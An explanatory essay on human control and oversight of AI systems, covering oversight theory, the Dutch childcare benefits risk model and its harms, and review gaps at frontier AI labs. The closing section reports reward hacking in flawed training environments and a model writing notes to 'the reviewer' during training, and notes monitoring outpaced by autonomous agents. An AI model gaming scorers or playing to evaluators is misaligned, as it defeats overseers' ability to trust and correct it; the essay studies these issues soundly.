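# Human control over AI systems from design to decommissioning

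## What control over an AI system means and when it can be exercised

Human control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is people's ability to start, constrain, change or stop what the system does, either before or while it operates. AI systems are computer programs that turn data into predictions, recommendations, text or actions, mostly by applying patterns extracted from many examples during training. Tax offices, hospitals, armies and software companies use them, and several parties share power over each system. The developer builds and trains it, the deployer puts it to use, and in many settings an employee called a reviewer checks its outputs one by one and approves or overrides them.

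Law and policy focus largely on the person who reviews an AI system's output. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and found calls to limit purely automated decisions and to preserve human discretion, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues report in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But reviewers with the same job title can have real power or almost none, depending on choices others made earlier about what the system looks for, which data it learned from, which cases reviewers see, and how long they have for each.

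### The stages of a system's life

Sterz and colleagues mention an AI tool that assesses university applications and makes recommendations to an admissions committee. It is a convenient example to follow from design to decommissioning because it is an ordinary system.

At the design stage, someone chooses the objective and the data. An admissions tool might predict first-year grades, the chance of finishing the degree, or resemblance to students the university admitted in the past, and each choice will rank the same applicants differently. The data will also reflect whatever habits past admissions committees had. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that designers should plan for supervision at this stage too. Designers should treat supervision as one of the system's uses, choose measures that would show whether it works, and set dates for checking. They write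 that, in practice, risk analysis is often done later and done poorly.

During training and testing, the developer fits the model to the data and measures its errors. A threshold score is often set at this stage, and no committee member opens a file that scores below it. Moving the threshold can affect who gets in more than anything the committee does afterwards, because its members never see those files.

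After testing, someone decides whether to release the model, and that decision can go against the test results. A developer can keep the model on its own computers and let customers send queries, or it can publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so publishing them is close to the developer's last act of control. Manheim and Homewood point out that the developer of an open-weight chatbot will generally have no oversight once others deploy it, and that users can bypass its safeguards through fine-tuning, or further training.

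Many decisions about an AI system are made while it is in operation. The deployer sets permissions, such as whether a tool may only rank applicants or may also send the rejection letters. The developer ships updates, and the way the system is used gradually changes. For example, a self-driving car's safety plan may rely on someone inside who can take over when rain blinds the sensors. If the operator starts using the car to carry unaccompanied children, the plan no longer works, even though the code has not changed.

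Decommissioning means permanently taking a system out of use and dealing with its data, its access rights, the processes that depend on it and the effects it leaves behind. The development process that Manheim and Homewood describe runs from planning to operation and has no step for this. The university would still have to find people able to read several thousand applications unaided, and decide whether to keep the old scores and whether to reconsider applicants whom a faulty version turned down.

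### Control and oversight

Policy texts often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, but Manheim and Homewood distinguish them. Following research on company boards, they define control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Control in this sense prevents failures and happens before or during operation, through technical means or day-to-day management. Oversight means watching and reviewing, either after the fact or at the level of management and governance. It detects failures, repairs the damage, or gives people a reason to be more careful next time.

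The amount of harm that oversight can prevent or undo varies. A bank that spots a fraudulent transfer soon enough can reverse it. An accident report cannot undo the accident, though it may keep another firm from repeating the mistake. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, happens before release, but its findings protect nobody until someone uses them to change the system or withhold it from release. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore depends on someone having control over the system.

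The distinction between control and oversight is less firm than the definitions suggest, because it depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood imagine an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees a finished process if the system is defined as the machines alone, but is a control inside the system if the definition includes the inspector. They concede that management chooses the boundary. That choice does not affect whether faulty goods reach a customer, however, so any arrangement should be assessed by whether the person can act before the effect occurs.

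Two common arrangements keep a person involved while an AI system operates. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action or decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The debate on weapons uses similar categories. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets that a human operator has selected, and a human-supervised weapon as one whose operation people can override.

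Neither human approval nor monitoring guarantees control. Manheim and Homewood describe loops in which a person only approves a result that the computer has already fixed, so the process remains automated. Monitoring can fail because a system runs too fast for anyone to step in, as a fuel injection system does. It can also fail when a language model rewrites part of a large program, because often even the program's developers don't understand what the change will do, and watching the changes achieves little. A deployer who announces that there is a human in the loop therefore hasn't yet shown that the system is under control. Manheim and Homewood also want the deployer to justify the method by stating which risk it addresses, under what conditions it works, how it can fail, and when somebody will check it.

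Human control over an AI system varies in when people exercise it and the level at which they act. In 2021, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum combined the two in a framework for autonomous weapons, which Manheim and Homewood adopt for AI in general. The framework covers control before, during and after deployment at each of three layers: the machine itself (technical), the people who work with it (socio-technical), and the institutions that supervise those people (governance).

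| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Institutions settle who answers to whom and supervise the preparations | No mechanism found | A forum demands explanations and can impose sanctions |
| Socio-technical | Operators learn the system's limits and set the controls | Operators follow what the system does and can intervene | Operators examine its behaviour and account for it |
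| Technical | The system receives the right goals and inputs | Feedback compares output with goal | People can verify and understand the output |

Under Manheim and Homewood's definition, only four of the nine cells count as control: the technical and socio-technical ones before and during deployment. The top row has a gap because Verdiesen and her co-authors found no process by which an institution could supervise a weapon while it was in use. Later investigators therefore have no independent record of what the operators did. Applying the scheme to other systems takes some care, because a weapon is used for a short, definite period, whereas an admissions tool can run for years. For such a tool, "after" has to mean after a particular decision, while the system continues to make new ones.

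### When control counts as meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks, as Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). The phrase still has no universally accepted definition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most detailed philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is that person's own. For example, someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble on the street and know that he ought to help, but be unable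 to leave the house. The process that keeps him inside does not respond to his reason to help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and arrive at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If an officer relies on a system to establish whether children are near a target, it must be such that it would report children if they were present and none if they were absent, across a wide range of circumstances and not just in the case at hand. An image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies gave good results without meeting this kind of requirement. It relied on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, and would have classified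 a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of tracking when the test data has the same accidental patterns as the training data.

Tracing requires that what the system does lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account. The idea comes from ordinary cases such as drunk driving. People blame a drunk driver who hits someone, even though he was unable to control the car, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this reasoning to cases involving several people and a machine. An airline pilot locked into an automatic collision-avoidance system may be responsible if he skipped a check before the flight. If he could not have known better, responsibility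 passes to inspectors, engineers or designers.

The same person must both understand what an AI system can do and feel responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one in this chain meets the condition, even though none of them intends harm.

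On this account, people can exercise control far from the action in time and space. A city, for example, gains control over self-driving cars by giving them their own lanes, away from cyclists and pedestrians. Control does not guarantee a good result. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack meets both conditions for control and is clearly culpable. The account is weakest in its use of the word "relevant", because whose reasons count, and how reliably the system must respond to them, depends on the norms of each field. Two people can therefore accept the theory and still disagree about whether a given system meets the conditions.

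### What a reviewer needs

Tracing is satisfied if somebody along the chain understands the system, but it does not specify what the person overseeing the system needs while it is in use. Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for this person to be effective, each of them necessary and all four together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a difference to the system or its effects. A "door close" button in a lift gives passengers no causal power once the building manager has disabled it. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing and what each possible intervention would bring about. A driver with a stuck speedometer can brake but cannot judge well when to do so. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which takes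 attention and a clear head. A lifeguard at the end of a double shift may lack both. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risks that the job exists to reduce. A personnel manager who must both invite the strongest candidates on paper and check the hiring software for unfairness has a motive to find the software fair.

The first three conditions are also the usual conditions of moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All of these come in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a given context. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people have some sense of when the conditions fail. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

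The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU authority, builds on the same four conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Several of the report's cases involve organisations that had people in place to oversee a system but withheld something they needed. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019, advisers could formally override a program that sorted the unemployed into three categories of support, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Staff on Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, worked under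 targets that rewarded the number of debt notices, and many processed the notices without proper review.

The Polish and Australian arrangements came close to token review, human review that the rules require but that has no real effect on the outcome. In each of these cases, someone above the frontline staff created the obstacle by setting a mandate, a workload or a target. Well-meant rules can also create obstacles. Sterz and colleagues suspect that a reviewer who must file a report after every override will sometimes let a doubtful output stand. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even against other evidence, also makes overrides less likely.

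### Feeling in control

The illusion of control is people's belief that they determine an outcome when their actions have little or no effect on it. The term goes back to experiments that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. Clark and Wohl describe the best known of them in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (2021). Office workers could buy a one-dollar lottery ticket, which was a card with a football player's picture on it. Twenty-seven of them chose a card from an array. The other 26 took the card the experimenter gave them, which matched the choice of somebody in the first group. Every ticket had the same chance of winning. Just before the draw, the experimenter asked the owners to name a price for selling their tickets back. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

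In another of the experiments, participants learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket either over successive days or all at once. They could then swap it for a ticket in a different lottery with obviously better odds. The worse ticket was kept by 64% of those who learned their numbers over successive days, compared with 32% of those who learned them all at once.

Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) counted more than 5,000 citations of Langer's lottery study, but later experiments have cast doubt on its result. Four attempts in 1995 to replicate it and a related result all failed, according to *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog. Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 preregistered experiments with over 10,000 participants and found that choosing had very little effect. A minority did rate their chosen box as more likely to hold a prize, but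 they had favoured that box before they chose it. Clark and Wohl accept this but still maintain that people hold almost magical beliefs about games of chance, and that choice is only one way of strengthening those beliefs.

Slot machines were given a "stopper" button for braking the reels. Many gamblers feel strongly that the button works, although the machine fixes the outcome at the moment of the spin. Patients with panic disorder who breathed air rich in carbon dioxide had fewer symptoms when they held an inactive dial that they believed could lower the level.

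Gamblers and patients differ from caseworkers, and none of this evidence establishes that clicking "approve" makes a reviewer feel in charge. The drone experiment suggests the opposite, since people without a real choice felt less connected to the result. The dial does show that a control that does nothing can reassure people. In an institution, such a control may reassure someone other than the reviewer. The EDPS warns that deployers and the people affected by a system may both wrongly assume that human operators will catch whatever goes wrong.

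### Early ignorance and late inertia

The natural remedy for a final check that may be ineffective is to intervene earlier, but this runs into what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change, but hard to change by the time those effects are plain. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that by then people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it resist change. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse and correct later, rather than a reliance on better forecasting.

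The dilemma is more severe at some stages of an AI system's life than at others. Testing before release lets developers learn about a system while it is still fairly easy to change, which is much of why the release decision matters. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can still alter or withdraw it after release, but one that has published the weights cannot recall the copies.

The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still examine what the system is doing and stop an output before it takes effect. This is right for a single case, since nobody at the design stage knows which applicant the tool will misjudge. But moving the threshold can change hundreds of rejections, while a reviewer who catches a wrong rejection changes only that one. The EDPS itself warns against treating human oversight as a safety net that justifies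 a defective system.

### Where the blame lands

Responsibility for an automated system's failure does not always fall on those who had the most control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced the term for cases in which a human who had only limited control over the system is blamed. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology. This can happen without anyone planning it.

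Elish applies the idea to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally choked off part of the cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened, both as designed, but the valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup pipes could not help because their valves had stayed shut after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator. They inferred it from another tank, which remained full, so they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the auxiliary pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

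Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error, and a presidential commission later wrote that it would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse. They had the power to act but lacked the information to act well. Much of the public account left out the people responsible for that: the designers of the control room, the managers who cut corners on valve tests and tolerated a pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, and the regulators who ignored the problems.

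It is not always clear how much control a person had. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Elish's article opens with the prospect of criminal charges against the driver. Investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone, as the EDPS recounts, and that Uber's design did too little to make sure she was watching the road. She could brake and had a duty to do so, but her job was to wait for an emergency and intervene at the last moment, which Elish observes humans do not do well.

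## The Dutch childcare benefits model: choices made at design

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff would check by hand. The model could not refuse anyone a benefit, and an official decided every case it selected, but other people had made most of the important decisions before a claim reached that official. In the same period the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

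Childcare benefit repays parents part of what they spend on registered day care. The share runs from a third of the costs for families with high incomes to 96% for those with low ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The state pays in advance and works out the final amount later, so any overpayment becomes a debt. Paying before checking also leaves room for fraud. The tax authority's benefits office focused increasingly on fighting fraud from 2011, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The "Bulgarian fraud" then strengthened this focus, after criminals brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

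### How the model scored a claim

Staff of the benefits office built the model in 2013 for childcare and rent benefits. The most detailed description is in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament dated 26 November. Once a month, before payments went out, the office's main computer system drafted decisions on claims. The model took in these drafts, which included the family's income, household and childcare costs, along with extra data such as the number of people registered at the address. It then scored each claim on several dozen indicators, including the type of care, the distance between home and day care, the number of children, existing benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

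The developers trained the model on thousands of claims that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. Training identified values at which an indicator separated the two groups. For example, if claims went wrong more often when the day care was over 10 kilometres from home, the model would use 10 kilometres as a cut-off. Indicators that separated the groups more sharply counted for more. In a second letter, the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* of 8 December 2021, the ministry added that the model weighed indicators in combination. Two people registered at one address might be a single parent and a child, or two adults without children, and only the second would be unusual for a childcare claim. Because the indicators were weighed together, the ministry could not say afterwards how much any one of them had contributed to the scores over the years.

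The model gave each claim a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. An employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the 100 highest-scoring claims went to officials each month, but the benefits office said it checked, in principle, every claim above 0.8 and then added the highest-scoring claims below that. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a later study of the manual checks, the office counted about 26,000 selected childcare claims. That is around 325 a month over some 80 months, so 100 cannot have been the usual number.

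Amnesty and the data protection authority both call the model self-learning. Staff still chose the candidate indicators and dropped those that were no longer useful, but the weights and cut-offs changed whenever they added new examples. Some of these examples came from checks on claims that the model had selected. This risked distorting the model, because a group that officials check more often will supply more examples of errors. The office also added claims picked at random, which should have reduced the distortion. But random selection could not correct errors in the judgments themselves, and for almost the whole life of the model officials judged claims by a standard that the ministry has since called too strict.

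### Choices made before any official saw a claim

The model's purpose is disputed. The benefits office described it as a way to catch mistakes early, before overpayments grew into large debts. But the government also presented it in 2013 as a measure against organised benefit fraud, and the developers trained the first version partly on cases from the forerunner of a register of fraud signals. Amnesty International therefore treats it as a fraud detection system. A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy concluded in 2024 that the original aim had been to find errors, and that in practice the authorities confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud. The training data could hardly have separated the two, because claims with honest mistakes and dishonest claims both counted as "incorrect". According to Amnesty International, which draws on an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the tax authority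 also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods.

The developers included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as an indicator because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in the staff's experience, applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. On the May 2018 scorecard, lacking Dutch nationality added 8 points to a claim's score, while having it subtracted 1. Lacking it was never enough on its own to get a claim selected. A foreigner's entitlement to the benefit depends on lawful residence, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no indicator for that in the model. It concluded that using nationality was discriminatory, and also unlawful because a less intrusive method was available. In December 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data, according to a news article in the AI Incident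 Database.

In 2013, the model's first year, the deputy national ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. After hearing the benefits office's explanation, he accepted that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but said that they could be in their effects. Collingridge's dilemma was mild here, because the office knew enough to investigate when the indicator would have been easy to remove.

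The scorecards show that the model counted a person with a Dutch and a foreign passport as Dutch, although some accounts, including *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), state that it used dual nationality as a risk factor. The confusion is understandable, because the benefits office also used nationality in separate searches for organised fraud. In one search, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led the office to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

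In October 2018 the office dropped the citizenship indicator from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict errors. In a sample month from 2019, people without Dutch nationality were still overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores, as were single parents and families with incomes under €20,000. Other indicators may have had the same effect as the citizenship indicator. In the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* of April 2022, the ministry identified one it had not previously discussed, the age of a person's citizen service number. The office's documentation described this as a way to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The ministry also pointed out that low-income families receive the highest benefits, which would explain part of the pattern, but it could not rule out bias.

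The number of available officials determined how far down the ranking the checks went. When few were free, they checked only the families with the highest scores. This kept delays short, but it also made a family's chance of being checked depend on that month's workload and on other families' scores, and it meant that nobody had to decide how likely an error should be before the office held up a payment.

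The rule for recovering money cost families the most. Through October 2019, if a document was missing or a parent had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid, an official could treat the entire claim as unfounded, stop the benefit and demand all of it back. For example, a family with childcare costs of €10,000 might be entitled to €9,600 and have to pay the remaining €400 itself. If the parent paid only €350, the family could have to repay the full €9,600 because of the €50 shortfall. The ministry attributes such outcomes both to a harsh benefits system and to the office's overly strict application of the law.

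The model probably directed checks towards the families whom the recovery rule could hurt most. The size of the parent's own contribution was often a strong indicator in the model, because officials had found more errors where the contribution was small. Low-income families make the smallest contributions and receive the largest subsidies, so they had the most to repay.

### What a high score meant for a family

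When a claim was selected for review, the decision was postponed until an official had checked it, which sometimes took months. Families making a new claim received nothing in the meantime, while those already receiving the benefit kept getting the old amount and waited only for any increase they had requested. Amnesty International says more broadly that selection suspended payments, but the ministry distinguishes new claims from benefits already being paid.

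The official then usually wrote to ask for evidence. If a parent did not reply fully, the law required the office to send a reminder before stopping the benefit. The office examined a sample of 600 childcare claims for *Resultaten van het onderzoek*. Officials had sent a first letter in 448 of these cases and received no reply or an incomplete one in 221, but they sent a reminder in only 71. In some workflows they stopped the benefit on the same day they sent the reminder. The ministry concedes that the office lost some documents or recorded them badly and then wrongly cut the benefit. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer.

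Officials lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the selected claims. The authority then labelled some parents as having shown "deliberate intent or gross negligence". According to Amnesty International, it did this by default when it considered someone a fraudster and they had to repay more than €3,000. Parents with this label could not get a repayment plan based on what they could afford. Almost 12% of the childcare claims that the model selected (3,085 of 26,054) led to the label. The figure for rent benefit was under 1%, perhaps because the sums were smaller and fewer debts exceeded €3,000.

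An official could also mark a family for special treatment, which sent every later claim or change to a manual check. This happened in 233 of the 600 childcare cases in the sample. The written instructions did not settle when to use the mark, so officials decided for themselves.

### What the officials knew and what they could change

Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received no information about why a claim had scored high. Amnesty took this from the data protection authority, which had relied on written statements by the tax authority. In one of them, the tax authority wrote that the official does not know why the system selects a case. A month after Amnesty published, the Ministerie van Financiën confirmed the finding to parliament and added that officials did not know the score either. All three accounts go back to the tax authority and its ministry, so they are not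 independent. The finding is still credible, because neither body had an obvious motive to invent something so unflattering.

Officials did not see a claim's score or the reason it was selected, but they knew that something had singled it out. Without the reason, they could not ask the one question that might have settled the matter, such as why the day care was so far from home. Instead, they tested the claim against the legal requirements and chose whether to ask for a few documents or for complete evidence covering a longer period. A wider request created more chances to find something missing. There is still a case for hiding the score itself, because a reviewer who sees 0.95 on a file may go looking for a fault, and automation bias would make this more likely.

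Officials had real power over individual claims and used it, leaving the benefit unchanged or raising it in 30 to 40% of cases. They could telephone a parent, send a reminder, or accept the papers they had. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power over the claim but poor epistemic access to the reasons for its selection. They had no say over the indicators, the number of files or the recovery rule. Their decisions became new training examples for the model, but decisions made under the strict rule mainly helped it find more claims that would fail under that rule.

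Data analysts and enforcement staff selected the indicators, and the benefits office's managers could stop the model. The ministry admits that the office reviewed the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the money that came in, but gave too little thought to the model's purpose and overall results. The office examined these only at the end of 2019. By then managers had already stopped running the model because they needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. They withdrew it permanently in July 2020 because it did not comply with European data protection law, and approved the assessment of its privacy risks only in March 2021.

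External oversight was slow partly because the tax authority gave a false answer. In July 2017 it told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The childcare model used nationality as an indicator for more than a year after that, and the benefits office had already removed it when its director corrected the answer in April 2019.

### Debts, children in care and compensation

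Nobody has an exact count of the families harmed. Frimpong, citing the parliamentary inquiry of 2020, puts the number of wrongly accused families at about 26,000. Amnesty International reports that by June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and the government had paid 19,000 of them at least €30,000 each. Individual debts easily reached tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes, and others went bankrupt or broke up.

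Youth protection services also took children from affected families into care. Frimpong puts the number at more than 1,600, citing Amnesty rather than government statistics. It is harder to establish how many of these children would have stayed at home without the debts. An official commission led by Hamer investigated the subject in its report *Erfenis van onrecht* ("Legacy of injustice"), and the cabinet responded with measures for the young people on 30 June 2025. In a progress letter of September 2026, published by 1848.nl as *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), the government described the harm as an accumulation of state interventions that began with the unjustified recoveries.

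Parliament set up its inquiry into the scandal in July 2020. The committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that December, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the authority had wrongly accused of fraud.

Compensation is still unfinished almost six years later. By the end of 2025 the government had completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases, as it reported in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). The remaining work covers additional damage, such as harm to health. Parents can enter their losses on a government website, which can produce an offer within a month, or tell their story to a foundation, which takes about three times as long. Four out of five choose the foundation. It completes around 300 cases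 a month and would have to reach at least 675 for everyone entitled to extra compensation to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In October 2026 the government was expected to miss this target, and the responsible state secretary told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

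The state's liability may also grow. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for damage suffered by the children of an affected parent. Eight days later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling with the government in a set of parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

### How much of the harm came from the model

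The model played a smaller role in the scandal than the scandal's reputation suggests. Amnesty International, the model's best-known critic, calls it a small but important part of the affair. Officials also checked claims because the amounts were high, or because parents used a childcare provider that a special anti-fraud team was investigating. The model selected more than 80,000 people, for rent and childcare benefit together, and about 5,500 of them are recognised victims of the scandal. That number is less than a third of the 19,000 parents whom the government had already paid by mid-2021, and some of the 5,500 may have been harmed by a different check.

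In *Resultaten van het onderzoek*, the benefits office's own study, staff compared 1,200 claims that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that officials treated the model's selections more harshly. In the main childcare samples, 146 of the 500 people whom the model had selected were recognised victims, as were 145 of the 500 whom officials had checked under a crude rule that picked out high benefits.

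The result has limits. The office was investigating itself, although two outside professors validated the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. More importantly, for both childcare samples, the researchers drew equal numbers of cases from each outcome, ranging from a stopped benefit to a higher one, and did not ask whether selecting those cases for review had been justified. They could therefore learn how officials handled claims, but not whether the model had selected the wrong families.

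The evidence against the model is much stronger on that second point. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare benefit applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face a check, as NL Times reported in *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The differences were larger for some individual forms of supervision. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry concluded that using the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation.

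Staff also used the scores more widely than the ministry first told parliament. In December 2021 it said that the anti-fraud team had not used the model in its investigations. The Ministerie van Financiën corrected this four months later, saying that a screening team had added risk scores to its assessments and could pass them on for those investigations. The accounting firm PwC found in 2023 that this wider use had not directly caused the office to cut or stop benefits.

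The model and the recovery rule therefore caused different parts of the harm. If officials had kept the model but recovered money proportionately, the parent with a €50 shortfall would still have faced a discriminatory check but would not have owed €9,600. Random selection under the old rule would have spread the checks more evenly and still produced ruinous debts, though probably fewer, because random checks would have found fewer faults.

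## Frontier AI laboratories: control before a model is released

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have handed to AI part of the work equivalent to choosing a model's indicators, which the Dutch tax authority's staff did themselves. People at the laboratories still decide what to train and when to release it, but they increasingly depend on AI tools to write the code and assess how a new model behaves.

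Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. These findings are compatible because a project moves at the speed of its slowest step, which may well be a person checking something. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by April 2026 its staff were using autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) on a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring could not handle. Software at Anthropic also reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

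Human control depends more on how much of the code a person has examined than on how much of it AI wrote. The most detailed figures on human review come from an ordinary software company.

### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

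The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. AI may not account for the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was a gain of 46%. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

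Human review did not keep up when the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with human comments fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented about three times a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting.

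Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, these percentages understate the change. They imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests received no human review. They also imply that people commented on more pull requests than before, so the reviewers had not become lazy. Reviewers did not approve AI-written changes less carefully, either. In the same month, these changes were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer between first review and merging.

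He and colleagues did not find the obvious signs of damage. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were not especially likely to follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests in general, 2.6-fold against 1.8-fold, but the data cannot show whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

The reviews that disappeared may have been catching few serious faults, or the faults may take longer to surface, such as code that nobody understands well enough to change two years later. The researchers claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They measured how much people reviewed, and finding out how many errors reviewers catch would take a different kind of experiment. A reviewer who approves code without comment may also have read every line. The company's own measure of success could not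 reveal that a growing part of its code had no human reader.

### Training tasks that nobody had time to vet

A bad training task can affect how a model behaves wherever people later use it, whereas a bad change to a product's code can often be undone in an afternoon. Frontier models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts practice tasks and an automatic scorer rewards success. Developers call a task and its scorer an environment. If the scorer has a flaw, the model may learn to earn a high score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Similarly, the Dutch model learned from officials' overly strict judgments.

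By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide what to do about each flag, and problems came in faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic's managers could still stop the process, and in April they froze all changes to the environments for about a month. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults that included reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only once staff had fixed them. In February it had also discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, after staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.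 They restarted from a copy saved before the model picked up the habit. This is close to what Collingridge wanted from decisions about technology, since the mistake was easy to reverse while the model was still in training.

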